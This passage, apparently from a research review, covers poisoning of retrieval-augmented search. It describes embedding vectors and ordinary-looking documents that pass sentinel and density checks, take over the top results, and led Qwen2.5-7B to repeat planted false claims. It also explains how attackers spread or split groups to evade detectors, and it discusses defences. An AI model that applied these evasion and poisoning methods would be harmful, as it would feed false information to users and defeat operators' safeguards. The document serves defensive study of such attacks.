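An attacker targeting a single query doesn't need a hub, because a vector identical to that query's embedding would rank first for it. Pathak and Sharma used the encoder BGE-large, 5,570 sentinels and an index of 100,000 documents on finance, COVID-19, scientific claims and nutrition. Such a vector passed the check for 50.6% of 10,200 queries. It passed more often for queries far from the average query, which have few sentinels nearby.

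In the coordinated attack, ten such vectors surround one query. All ten nearly always passed the check, and they filled an average of 9.96 of the top ten search results. On a live index with HNSW, a common method for fast approximate search, they filled 9.9.

Pathak and Sharma then tried checks on groups of documents. One flags new documents that are unusually similar to each other, and it caught every tightly packed group. Attackers who spread their vectors farther apart got past it and still filled the results. Adding a check for new documents that serve the same sentinels cut the attackers' share to 4.5 out of ten results. Tightening the thresholds did not lower that share further until the checks flagged every honest upload of related documents.

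How much attackers gain despite the checks depends heavily on the setup. On a collection of general web pages, they kept 7.8 places. When Pathak and Sharma rebuilt the checks for each of five encoders with a different choice of sentinels, the attackers kept 7.6 to 9.3, including 8.8 on BGE-large itself. Attackers can also hide a group by splitting it across several database servers if each server checks only its own documents.

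### How far does the impossibility result reach?

Pathak and Sharma argue that no check at this stage can work, however clever it is. Let A be the distribution of groups of documents that an attacker submits, and B the distribution of groups that honest users submit. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any one event. An alarm is an event, so for every detector that sees only the submitted embeddings and the sentinels,

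detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(A, B).

If TV(A, B) were 0.05, a detector with 1% false alarms could catch at most 6% of attacks. The bound covers Mahalanobis tests, including two-sided ones, and any detector a defender might train, unless the detector uses other information, such as who submitted a document.

The inequality is sound, but it only rules out detection if TV(A, B) is close to zero. To test whether it is, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of groups, using features such as the similarities within each group, the sentinel counts and the eigenvalues of the group's covariance matrix. It perfectly separated attacks from ordinary uploads, including those on niche topics. It failed, with an AUC of 46%, only against honest uploads that the researchers had constructed by moving the embeddings of groups of related documents to places where the check admits attackers.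 At 1% false alarms on a mixture that included these uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the constructed uploads.

A classifier that succeeds proves that TV(A, B) is large, but one that fails doesn't prove that it is small, since a better classifier might succeed. It is also unclear how often honest users submit uploads like the constructed ones. If they rarely do, a trained detector could catch far more than 4.2% of these attacks without flagging too many honest users. Measuring where real uploads fall would settle this. The researchers moved their uploads into that region by calculation, which doesn't show how often real ones fall there.

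The attack is practical. Pathak and Sharma wrote ten ordinary-looking documents per target, each containing the words of the query followed by a false claim. The check admitted them all, and they filled the top ten search results. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that answered from the retrieved documents, repeated the false claim for 88% of the targets and never did so without the planted documents. A perplexity filter flagged none of these texts, whose median perplexity was 33, compared with 41 for normal documents. It flagged all the HotFlip texts, which had a median of about 32,000.

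Pathak and Sharma also propose a detector that runs after the search. It looks for recently added documents that dominate the results for one query but that hardly any other query retrieves. Many different queries retrieve documents on a genuine new topic, while only the target query retrieves the attackers' documents. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest new uploads, the detector caught every attack with a 1% false alarm rate. These attackers weren't trying to avoid it, so this result deserves the same caution as the perfect score of Borji's Mahalanobis detector. Pathak and Sharma expect that attackers could wait until their documents are no longer new or submit extra queries to make the documents look popular.

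### The case for detecting anyway

Informed attackers can weaken or evade a covariance-based detector, but they may need more queries or produce worse text. Yoo and colleagues tested attackers who knew how robust density estimation works but lacked full access to the model. Most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text between the classes, where it has low probability under the Gaussian fitted to each class. The informed attackers kept changing words until the classifier was more certain of the wrong label. This lowered the detector's AUC on film reviews by 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 92.0% and 94.7%. One attack needed an average of 786 queries to the classifier per text instead of 625. Attackers with full access could evade the detector, but their texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less of the original meaning.

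The defender can also respond by adjusting the classifier. After Yoo and colleagues did this using 80 attacks that the detector had already caught, the AUC against the informed attackers rose to between 94.2% and 95.6%.

The AUC of 0% in Wanger's experiment means that every altered vector scored as less unusual than every clean one, so a two-sided test, which also flags unusually low scores, would have caught them all. Attackers who knew this could aim for a typical score, but they would have a narrower range to hit.

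Combining different signals looks more promising than adding more tests of the same kind. The changes that weakened the density detector made attacked texts easier to spot by their perplexity and rare words. Against one of the informed attacks on RoBERTa, the rare-word detector had an AUC of 95.3%, compared with 92.0% for robust density estimation. Wang and colleagues saw a related pattern while training DA3: when confidence improved, Mahalanobis distance often worsened, especially early in training. Combining detectors doesn't help if they share a weakness. In Borji's image experiments, an attacker who accounted for features from two of the classifier's layers got past every covariance-based detector tried.

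How much the attacker knows also matters. Wanger gave the attacker full access to the detector, and Pathak and Sharma gave theirs the encoder, the threshold and all the sentinels. Pathak and Sharma therefore call their claims conservative, but assuming a strong attacker is conservative only when claiming that a defence works. An operator could make it harder to plan an attack around the sentinels by keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. This might not be enough, since Borji's attacker didn't need the detector's parameters, and the documents that fooled Qwen2.5-7B were apparently written from the target query alone.
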